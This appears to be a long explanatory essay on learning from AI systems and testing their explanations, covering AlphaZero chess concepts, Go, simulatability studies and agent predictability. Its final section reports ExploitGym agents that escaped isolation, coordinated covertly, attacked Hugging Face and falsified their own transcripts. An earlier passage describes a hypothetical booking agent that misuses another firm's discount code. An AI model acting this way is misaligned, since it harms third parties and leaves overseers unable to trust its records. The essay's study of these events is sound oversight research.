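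Participants in the 2018 study could not learn one concept from examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the rule that the program had found. This result meets Michie's standard and shows that people can easily use some ideas that they struggle to discover. In a separate experiment, people found programs harder to understand when an invented concept had an anonymous symbol instead of a meaningful name.

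The programs in this study produced rules that people could read, an advantage that neural networks lack. A network that plays chess produces moves instead, so people trying to learn from it are in roughly the same position as Roycroft was.

### From AlphaZero's activations to a chess concept

AlphaZero, the chess program that Schut and colleagues studied, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out continuations. Much of what it learned is familiar to humans. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations, although the network had never seen a human game. Anyone looking for concepts in M−H, the knowledge that only the machine has, first has to filter out the concepts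 humans already know.

The final version of the study is Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, one clearly stronger than the other. They kept the positions where the two disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version had probably learned something that the weaker one had not.

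In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that the preferred line contains more of some concept, and they looked for the concept vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is its activation at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j. T is the length of the line, and T̃ is the last move at which the researchers looked for a branch. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small forces most entries to zero, leaving only those needed to separate the lines. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

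As written, the problem has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, so a working version has to rule it out, for example by requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two sides of each inequality. Suppose an activation has only three numbers. One move into the preferred line it is (4, 1, 2), and one move into the rejected line it is (2, 1, 3). A move later, the two activations are (5, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3). The differences are (2, 0, −1) and (2, −1, −1). The smallest v that gives a gap of 1 both times is (0.5, 0, 0), so the concept depends only on the first number. In the layer that Schut and colleagues mostly used, an activation has 16,384 numbers.

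The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequalities held for about 99% of new positions when the concept was the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a standard set of strategic themes, and only about 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program. When the researchers strengthened the vector for a strategic theme inside the network, AlphaZero could get better at puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these vectors affect how it plays.

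### Two filters

Most candidate vectors were not useful for teaching because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether a weaker network could learn each concept before asking grandmasters to learn it.

The researchers first collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the concept's inequalities, and split them into training and test sets. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version, the teacher, in fewer than 20% of the test positions. It could play chess but had apparently not learned the concept. The researchers then trained the student to imitate the teacher's move probabilities on the training prototypes and measured how often the two chose the same move in the test positions, which were not used in training.

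As a control, another copy of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's choices as the answers, and it improved much less. Training on a concept's prototypes took some students to a level that would have required 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play. Schut and colleagues report that choosing students in this way removed 97.6% of the concepts.

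The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games into the network, then counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The board positions in the two sets were about equally varied, so the gap probably comes from how the network represents them.

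To score a single concept, they tried to rebuild its vector from the k main directions of the human games, and again from the k main directions of AlphaZero's games:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖².

Each u is one of the main directions, and β and γ are the weights that bring the sum as close to v as possible. If the human directions leave an error of 0.3 and AlphaZero's leave 0.1, the novelty is 0.2. A concept had to score above zero for every k tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teaching test, and about 17 of those would also pass the novelty test.

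The score measures what is unusual in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and that is not quite the same as what people don't know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely play it because it's too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical score because they thought any description of a new concept would sound like old ones, making novelty hard to judge in words.

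### Four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the trial. Each player worked on puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they solved the puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

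*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint, gives the scores as percentages, which imply these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The published version gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, which would make the total 24 of 51. But it still gives that player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16.

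All four players improved, and because the puzzles were split at random, the later ones were not systematically easier. But the numbers are small. The first player accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions, and the other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of eleven puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, these results give a standard error of at least 0.32. At that minimum, the gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues call the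 trial a proof of concept.

I put little weight on the exact size of the gain, because nobody knows how the players would have done without these concepts.

The trial had no control group. By the third phase, the players had seen a dozen or more puzzles in which AlphaZero made a surprising move, and they may simply have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas for a living. However, their student networks trained on a concept's prototypes also got better at random positions, which is some reason for caution. To meet Michie's standard, the trial would need a fairer comparison, in which other grandmasters saw the same number of AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions.

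A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is stronger than any person, so its move is usually a good one, but a player can match it without understanding it. In the first phase, one player correctly pushed a pawn in front of the king but missed the quiet queen move that AlphaZero had planned to play next. Scoring can also err in the other direction, since players in the third phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong.

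### A concept that one player learned and one that did not get across

One player went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that the researchers describe as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. In an early puzzle, the player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where a pawn could advance to attack it, and then brought it back to the square the player had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

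After the lesson, the player found a bishop move that forces a rook onto a passive square, and another that discourages an enemy pawn advance. These moves fit the researchers' description, but so would many other good moves. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the examples have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. The player may have learned AlphaZero's concept or a broader habit of preparing before attacking.

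The preprint also describes a player who did not learn the concept of using space on the board to make up for missing pieces. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle from the first phase, but in the third phase considered the correct pawn move and rejected it, because Black could reply with a rook move that held on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero's calculation continues past that reply to positions where the rook is badly placed. The researchers suggest that people give more weight than AlphaZero to material and to the king's safety, and that this concept may need more examples.

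The players had no way to ask why their own move was worse. Schut and colleagues propose letting them try moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which may help more than giving them more examples. This would be a simple version of the conversational teaching that Kim and Hewitt later proposed. Nobody checked whether the players still remembered the ideas months later or could teach them to someone else.

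### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a machine's discovery can survive among people once the machine is gone. Its 1,155 participants played a much simpler game than chess, in which they made ten moves through a network of linked positions. Each link was worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only the losing links led to the ones worth 400. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected them to miss this strategy.

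The researchers divided the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In 15 populations, all the players were human. In the other 15, the first generation consisted of five people and three programs that had learned the game by trial and error, and the later generations were all human. During a five-minute practice period, the people got through six networks and the programs through 1,000.

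Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched their chosen player's moves, copied them, then tried the same network themselves. Afterwards, they recorded their own play for the next generation. Every network in the experiment was different, so memorising a sequence of moves would not have helped with later ones.

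In nine of the 15 mixed populations, some players in every later generation used the winning strategy. In the other six, people learned it from the machines, but it later died out. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The mixed populations' advantage over the human-only populations fell from about 405 points per player in the first generation after the machines to about 229 in the last.

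Players also wrote down how they had approached the game, although nobody in the next generation saw these notes. In the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of players in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the human-only populations did, except in the one where a player had found the strategy. The players in the mixed populations who mentioned it could put the machine's discovery into words, while the grandmasters' scores can't show whether they could do the same. The other players in the mixed populations may have used the strategy without being able to state it, never learned it, or left it out of their notes.

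Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change how people solve problems in the long run:

- People rarely find the strategy by themselves.
- People can learn it and teach it to others.
- People can tell that it works better than what they do now.

The experiment was designed to satisfy all three, so the researchers used a computer simulation to test what happens when one is missing. In the simulation, machines made a lasting difference only when the strategy was hard for people to discover but not too hard to teach. The effect also disappeared when the simulated learners picked their teachers at random instead of choosing the most successful.

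The condition about learning explains much of the difference between this game and Roycroft's ending. Thompson's database played better than any person, and it had winning lines that people had not found themselves. But nobody had a rule for two bishops against a knight as short as "accept losses early". Brinkmann and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in the same category as the database because its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions.

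### What Go players changed after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from real competition. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and professionals soon had access to programs of similar strength. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a strong Go program would have chosen.

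Professional Go players' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but it's hard to think of another change at the time that could explain such a shift.

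We can't tell from better moves alone how much the players understand. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game, and that their moves came to agree more often with the program's. Players could have achieved this by memorising openings, because early positions recur from game to game and later ones hardly ever do. They could also have learned general principles from the programs for the opening, where players have the least to calculate from.

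The early corner invasion in Go shows how players could copy a program's move without understanding it. Before AlphaGo, teachers usually warned against invading a corner early, because the invader gains a small territory while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Strong programs often invade early, and professionals now do too. A player can memorize the move and its usual continuation, but needs to understand it to judge when nearby stones make the wall more valuable than the corner, and to respond when an opponent leaves the usual continuation. Researchers could test this understanding by giving professionals unfamiliar positions in which the early invasion is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and asking them to choose a move before they consult a program.

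## Testing whether an explanation lets people predict the system

If an explanation tells someone how a system decides, it should help her predict what the system will do with inputs she hasn't seen, so unfamiliar inputs can test the explanation. Simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can make such predictions.

In a forward test, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In a counterfactual test, she sees an input and the system's output, then predicts what the output would be if the input were different. For example, she sees that a program judged a 45-year-old man to have heart disease, and predicts whether it would judge the same of a 65-year-old with the same symptoms. Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), and Chen and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to language models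 in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023).

Chen and colleagues measured only how often predictors were right when they had the explanation. That figure is hard to interpret, because people can often guess what a system will do without any explanation. The newer studies therefore report the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Suppose an auditor predicts a bank program's decisions on 100 loan applications. She gets 62 right from the applications alone and 70 right when she also has the program's explanations, so the gain is 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest improvement that was possible:

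normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The auditor could have improved by at most 38 points, so her normalised gain is 0.08/0.38, or about 21%.

### Explanations that give away the answer

The auditor could gain 8 points even if she learned nothing from the explanations. Suppose 30 of them contain a phrase such as "income too low to approve". She can copy the decision from the phrase without learning how the program weighs income.

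| Explanation | Applications | Right without it | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives away the decision | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| Doesn't give it away | 70 | 44 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 62 | 70 |

Her accuracy fell from 63% to 57% on the 70 applications where she had to work out the decision from the explanation. Her overall accuracy still rose because the other 30 explanations gave away the decision, which added twelve correct answers.

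Hase and other colleagues proposed a correction for this kind of leakage in 2020. A counterfactual test avoids the most obvious form of leakage, because the predictor knows the original answer in both conditions, and an explanation that repeats that answer doesn't give her the answer to the new question.

### Predicting judgements about patients and employees

Mayne and colleagues report the most favourable recent results. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to judge short profiles and explain their judgements. A typical profile listed details such as a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol, and the model had to decide whether he had heart disease. In other questions, the models had to decide whether an employee would leave their job, or whom a car should hit in a moral dilemma.

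For most profiles, the researchers could pick a second real profile from the same data that differed in at most two features. Five language models then predicted the judgement on the second profile, once given only the first judgement and once given the explanation as well. This produced 7,000 pairs of questions for each model.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors. Without explanations, they correctly predicted 64% to 75% of a model's judgements, depending on the model. Explanations raised that accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

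No predictor could have been right every time, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness overlook this and shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. Mayne and colleagues, however, measured the effect for two models. A predictor who always knew the model's most common answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78% for one and 91% for the other. The actual gain was about 35% for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

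But some of the gain may not come from learning about the particular model. Without explanations, the predictors expected too many changes. When a model's judgement stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, and explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. Any sensible argument for the first judgement might have had a similar effect.

To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Across the five model families, an unrelated model's explanation produced about nine-tenths of the gain from the model's own explanation.

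Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth of the benefit, which they take as evidence that models have privileged access to how they decide. The difference is statistically significant in every model family, but it is only about one more correct prediction in 100. Most of the benefit seems to come from a good account, which another model can write, of why a model might reach that judgement.

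Some explanations misled the predictors. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation. These figures may include cases that the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation.

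### What people gained

All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question that required some general knowledge and had to predict its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

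With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. This gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700 could well be chance, and it doesn't justify the abstract's claim that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so an outsider in their position would be much more confident but hardly more accurate.

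The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a rule that also settles the follow-up question. Some volunteers found such a rule, but others were misled by an irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

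Language models gained far more on the same kind of task, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Those figures probably overstate how much they learned, because the models could apparently decline to guess. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was only 40.5%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. If refusals counted as errors, the explanations may have raised the score partly by making the model guess more often.

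On the questions that both people and the model answered, their predictions agreed only about 60% of the time. So a language model is a poor substitute for people, at least for testing whether an explanation helps people.

### Training a model to mention hints

Developers could try to make explanations more useful by rewarding the ones that help with prediction. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model's chain of thought when it let a second language model predict the first model's answer to a changed question.

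In one version, the original question included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and the changed question did not. A useful chain of thought would therefore include the hint as a reason for the answer if the hint had changed it, and not otherwise.

Before training, the second model detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer on problems about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. In another problem, a woman had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user thought this was no big deal. The trained model wrote that people would typically consider it unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to the user's view.

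Training helped much less, raising accuracy by only about two points, when Hase and Potts changed questions in more ordinary ways, such as by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". On two of the four sets of problems, the improvement came from answers that had become easier to predict, not from more informative reasoning. Accuracy did not improve on a fifth set, a broad test of academic knowledge.

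Training also had little effect on how well models reported hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. On a scale that combines detected hints and false alarms, the score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one, so little of the improvement carried over between these closely related kinds of hint.

### Unusual behaviour with no planted cause

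Researchers who plant a hint know what to remove. When a chatbot does something strange in an ordinary conversation, someone first has to find the cause. *Would this change your answer?* describes an automated way to do this:

1. A model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
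3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers to each version and compares how often the behaviour occurs.
4. An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the cases with high scores.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function produces numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma put the range at 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. The names max and min suggest a range that the code doesn't produce, and when the agent renamed them a and b, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers.

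Each experiment gives the researchers a claim to test predictors on, such as "Renaming the inputs would change how often Gemma makes this mistake." A predictor reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The researchers count a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent thought each one was promising enough to test.

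The researchers first tested whether tools that read activations would help. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, one kind at a time. Opus ranked a true claim above a false one about 81% of the time, both from the conversation alone and with each of the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of them, falling from 79% to 65% with the natural language autoencoder. Adam Karvonen, who ran these experiments, had also led the work on activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to want this result.

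The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature the edit would change, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the feature as a cause for only 3 of 479 true claims.

The autoencoder's descriptions could also suggest the wrong cause. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named one. Gemma used "xqc", which it copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor who read them wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't change Gemma's choice. A predictor who saw only the conversation got this right.

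Such tools have done better at finding secrets that researchers planted through training. A secret word can show up in the activations even if it appears nowhere in the conversation, and an auditor can notice that it doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary mistake is often in the prompt itself, where it is hard to recognise which of many visible details matters.

### Why trained explanations misled strong predictors

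The same researchers then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour. They used the agents' reports as training examples, which named the causes and described the experiments behind them. Five language models of different strengths then judged claims about the two models' behaviour, with and without seeing the two models' explanations.

Explanations from the untrained models helped none of the predictors. Explanations from the trained models helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate. Training taught the models to describe specific edits and confidently predict their effects, but these predictions were often wrong.

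The same explanations can help a weak predictor and hurt a strong one. Suppose they lead to the right prediction 65% of the time, and every predictor follows them. A weak predictor who is right 55% of the time from the conversation alone gains 10 percentage points, while a strong one who is right 80% of the time loses 15. The strong predictor should ignore the bad explanations, but these can be as specific and confident as the good ones.

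In a separate test with hints, the trained Qwen3-8B's explanations were almost as likely to attribute a moral verdict to the user's stated opinion when the opinion hadn't changed the verdict (82% of cases) as when it had (84%). The larger model's explanations distinguished these cases better, with rates of 31% and 61%.

### Why the studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that ordinary explanations help, while *Would this change your answer?* found that they don't. The tasks partly explain the difference. A profile has a short list of features, so an explanation that names the important ones covers much of what could change. A long conversation has far more details, so an explanation may omit the one that matters.

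Results vary even among questions with a similar format. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the average normalised gain was 43% for judgements about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a normalised gain of −30%.

The gain from explanations also depends on how well the predictor does without them. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations added 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors and about 5 for the two stronger ones. Normalisation shrinks this difference but doesn't remove it. Gemini 3 Flash did as well without explanations as Gemma 3 27B did with them, at just over 79%. A study can therefore find a larger benefit just because it used weaker predictors.

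An explanation that looks like a discovery may add little to what a strong predictor can already guess. Anthropic's researchers used their natural language autoencoder to help trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. *Would this change your answer?* gave Claude Opus 4.5 only a description of the behaviour, and that cause was among its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts. For the rigged calculation tool that returned 492, the published cause was among the first three guesses in every attempt. An investigator could therefore come up with the right explanation without the autoencoder, but would still have to find out which guess was right.

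Hase and Potts made their ordinary questions harder in a different way, by selecting ones on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer. A predictor that gave its own answer would therefore fail to predict the model's. Yet on two sets of problems, the model's reasoning initially added only 1.5 points to the predictor's score. A low score without explanations leaves room for a gain, but the explanation still has to contain information that helps the predictor.

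Explanations also help less with cases that differ more from the one explained. When Mayne and colleagues allowed profiles to differ in three or five features instead of one, the normalised gain fell. An explanation of one judgement mostly describes how the model treats similar cases, so the predictor needs other knowledge for the rest. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The predictor then has to say whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. She can understand the explanation and still not know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. An agent's circumstances change with every action, so it can move even further from the case it explained.

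None of these differences fully explains the small gain among Hong and Roth's volunteers, who were about as accurate without explanations as the weaker language models in Mayne and colleagues' study. People may benefit less from such explanations than language models do. Researchers could test this by giving people the same profiles and explanations those models used.

### Good predictions from false explanations

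A false explanation can produce correct predictions as long as testers don't change whatever actually causes the behavior. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts. Its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

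Someone who believed the explanation could still predict the model's choice if the researchers varied only the instructions for the story, but her predictions would be wrong once they moved the show. A high score therefore supports an explanation only for the kinds of change that the testers tried, and they may not think of the one that would show the explanation is wrong.

Sometimes no new input would distinguish two explanations. For example, the two accounts of the exclusive-or network predict the same output for every possible input, so they would get identical scores.

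A true explanation can also fail the test because the reader can't use it. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations written for the user, which averaged 135 words, helped predictors more than the chains of thought, which averaged 722. This suggests that extra detail can get in the way, though it doesn't show that the chain of thought is the truer account. A correct attribution graph that takes hours to read might not help a volunteer who has a minute to answer.

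People who can run a system don't need to predict its response to a changed input, because they can try it and see. Outsiders often can't do this. If a child is denied a drug because of a hospital program's output, the parents can't rerun the program with a different age, so an explanation that makes their predictions even modestly more accurate could be useful to them.

Even people with full access to a model cannot answer some questions about it. For example, editing a sentence in the prompt cannot remove a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. *Would this change your answer?* uses its test as a proxy for such questions, where people most need an explanation and have the fewest ways to check it. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, that is a reason to distrust what it reports about hidden suspicions, but success would not guarantee that those reports are right.

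## Predicting and reconstructing what an agent does over many steps

An explanation of a single answer covers one input, but an agent's actions produce many of its later inputs. The agent also relies on a memory that may be incomplete, tools that may return wrong results, and messages from other agents. Someone can therefore have a correct explanation of every step and still not know why the agent produced the final result.

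Suppose a company tells an agent to book a flight for less than £300. The cheapest flight costs £320, so the agent looks for a discount code. It finds one meant for another firm's staff, hears from a second agent that the code works, and books the flight for £280. "The code brought the price below the limit" faithfully explains the last step, but it doesn't explain why the agent cheated an airline. To understand that, the company needs to know that the task was impossible as set and that the agent treated the price limit as more binding than the code's terms.

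Predicting a whole task is also harder than predicting a single step. If an outsider predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and her errors are independent, she will get all 20 steps of a task right only 36% of the time. But someone who knows an agent's goals and beliefs can often guess the outcome without predicting every step.

### What behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs

People predict each other all the time using only what they have seen each other do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far this can go with an AI system. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model, a set of rules for how things in the world affect each other, and used it to estimate the results of each possible decision and pick the one with the best average result. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that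 its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the environment where people have observed it.

These assumptions favor the observer, because she knows what the agent is trying to achieve and that it is competent. She may still be unable to predict what it will do when something changes.

In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. The hospital wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which neither the hospital nor the AI can tell apart. The table shows which treatment works for each type, first without the drug and then with it, under two causal models.

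| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Works without the drug | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |
| Recovery rate | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

The two models agree about everything the hospital has observed. An AI with model 1 will give the new patients treatment B, while an AI with model 2 will give them treatment A. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

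The observer can still work out limits. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good. If everyone gets B, these patients contribute recoveries equal to 40% of all patients, and if everyone gets A, 20%. She knows nothing about how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once they take the drug. In the worst case for B, none of them recover on B and all of them recover on A. B's recovery rate is then 40% and A's is 20% + 60% = 80%, so B is 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues write this as

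smallest advantage of B = P_B(good, recovers) + P_A(good, doesn't recover) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

P_B(good, recovers) is the share of patients on B who have good blood pressure and recover, and P_A(good, doesn't recover) is the share on A who have good blood pressure and don't recover. The same calculation for A gives 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If either number were above zero, the observer could rule out the other treatment. Both are negative, so she can't rule out either treatment.

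Past behaviour is a good guide to new situations that mostly resemble old ones, so she would do better if the change affected fewer people. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and that those among them who recovered made up 80% of all patients on B but only 10% of all patients on A. With the drug, B's recovery rate would be at least 80% and A's at most 20%, so a competent AI would choose B whichever model it had.

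Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching the agent in several environments can narrow the limits. If the agent learns that something will change but the observer doesn't know how it will change, she can't rule out any decision, however much data she has. She can also never tell from behaviour alone whether a decision is fair according to the agent's own model, in the sense that the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

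The limits get wider when the assumptions hold only roughly. If the AI's probabilities can be slightly wrong, the two numbers in the example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. These results apply to observers who can see only an agent's behaviour. Someone who can read its reasoning might be able to tell which model it is using. Investigators had a chance to try this in the summer of 2026.

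### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had some warning of this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. They could see what the agents were doing but did not foresee what it would lead to.

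OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes two main records. The first was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought.

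At first, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

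For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost every transcript that mentioned the message board. The investigators repeated the test with 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93 of them and identified the probable author of another six. They then discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A search of the smaller set of transcripts had missed this.

Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so in practice the investigators could not work out what had happened in the incident by reading all the records themselves. They gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and picked out passages for the investigators to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

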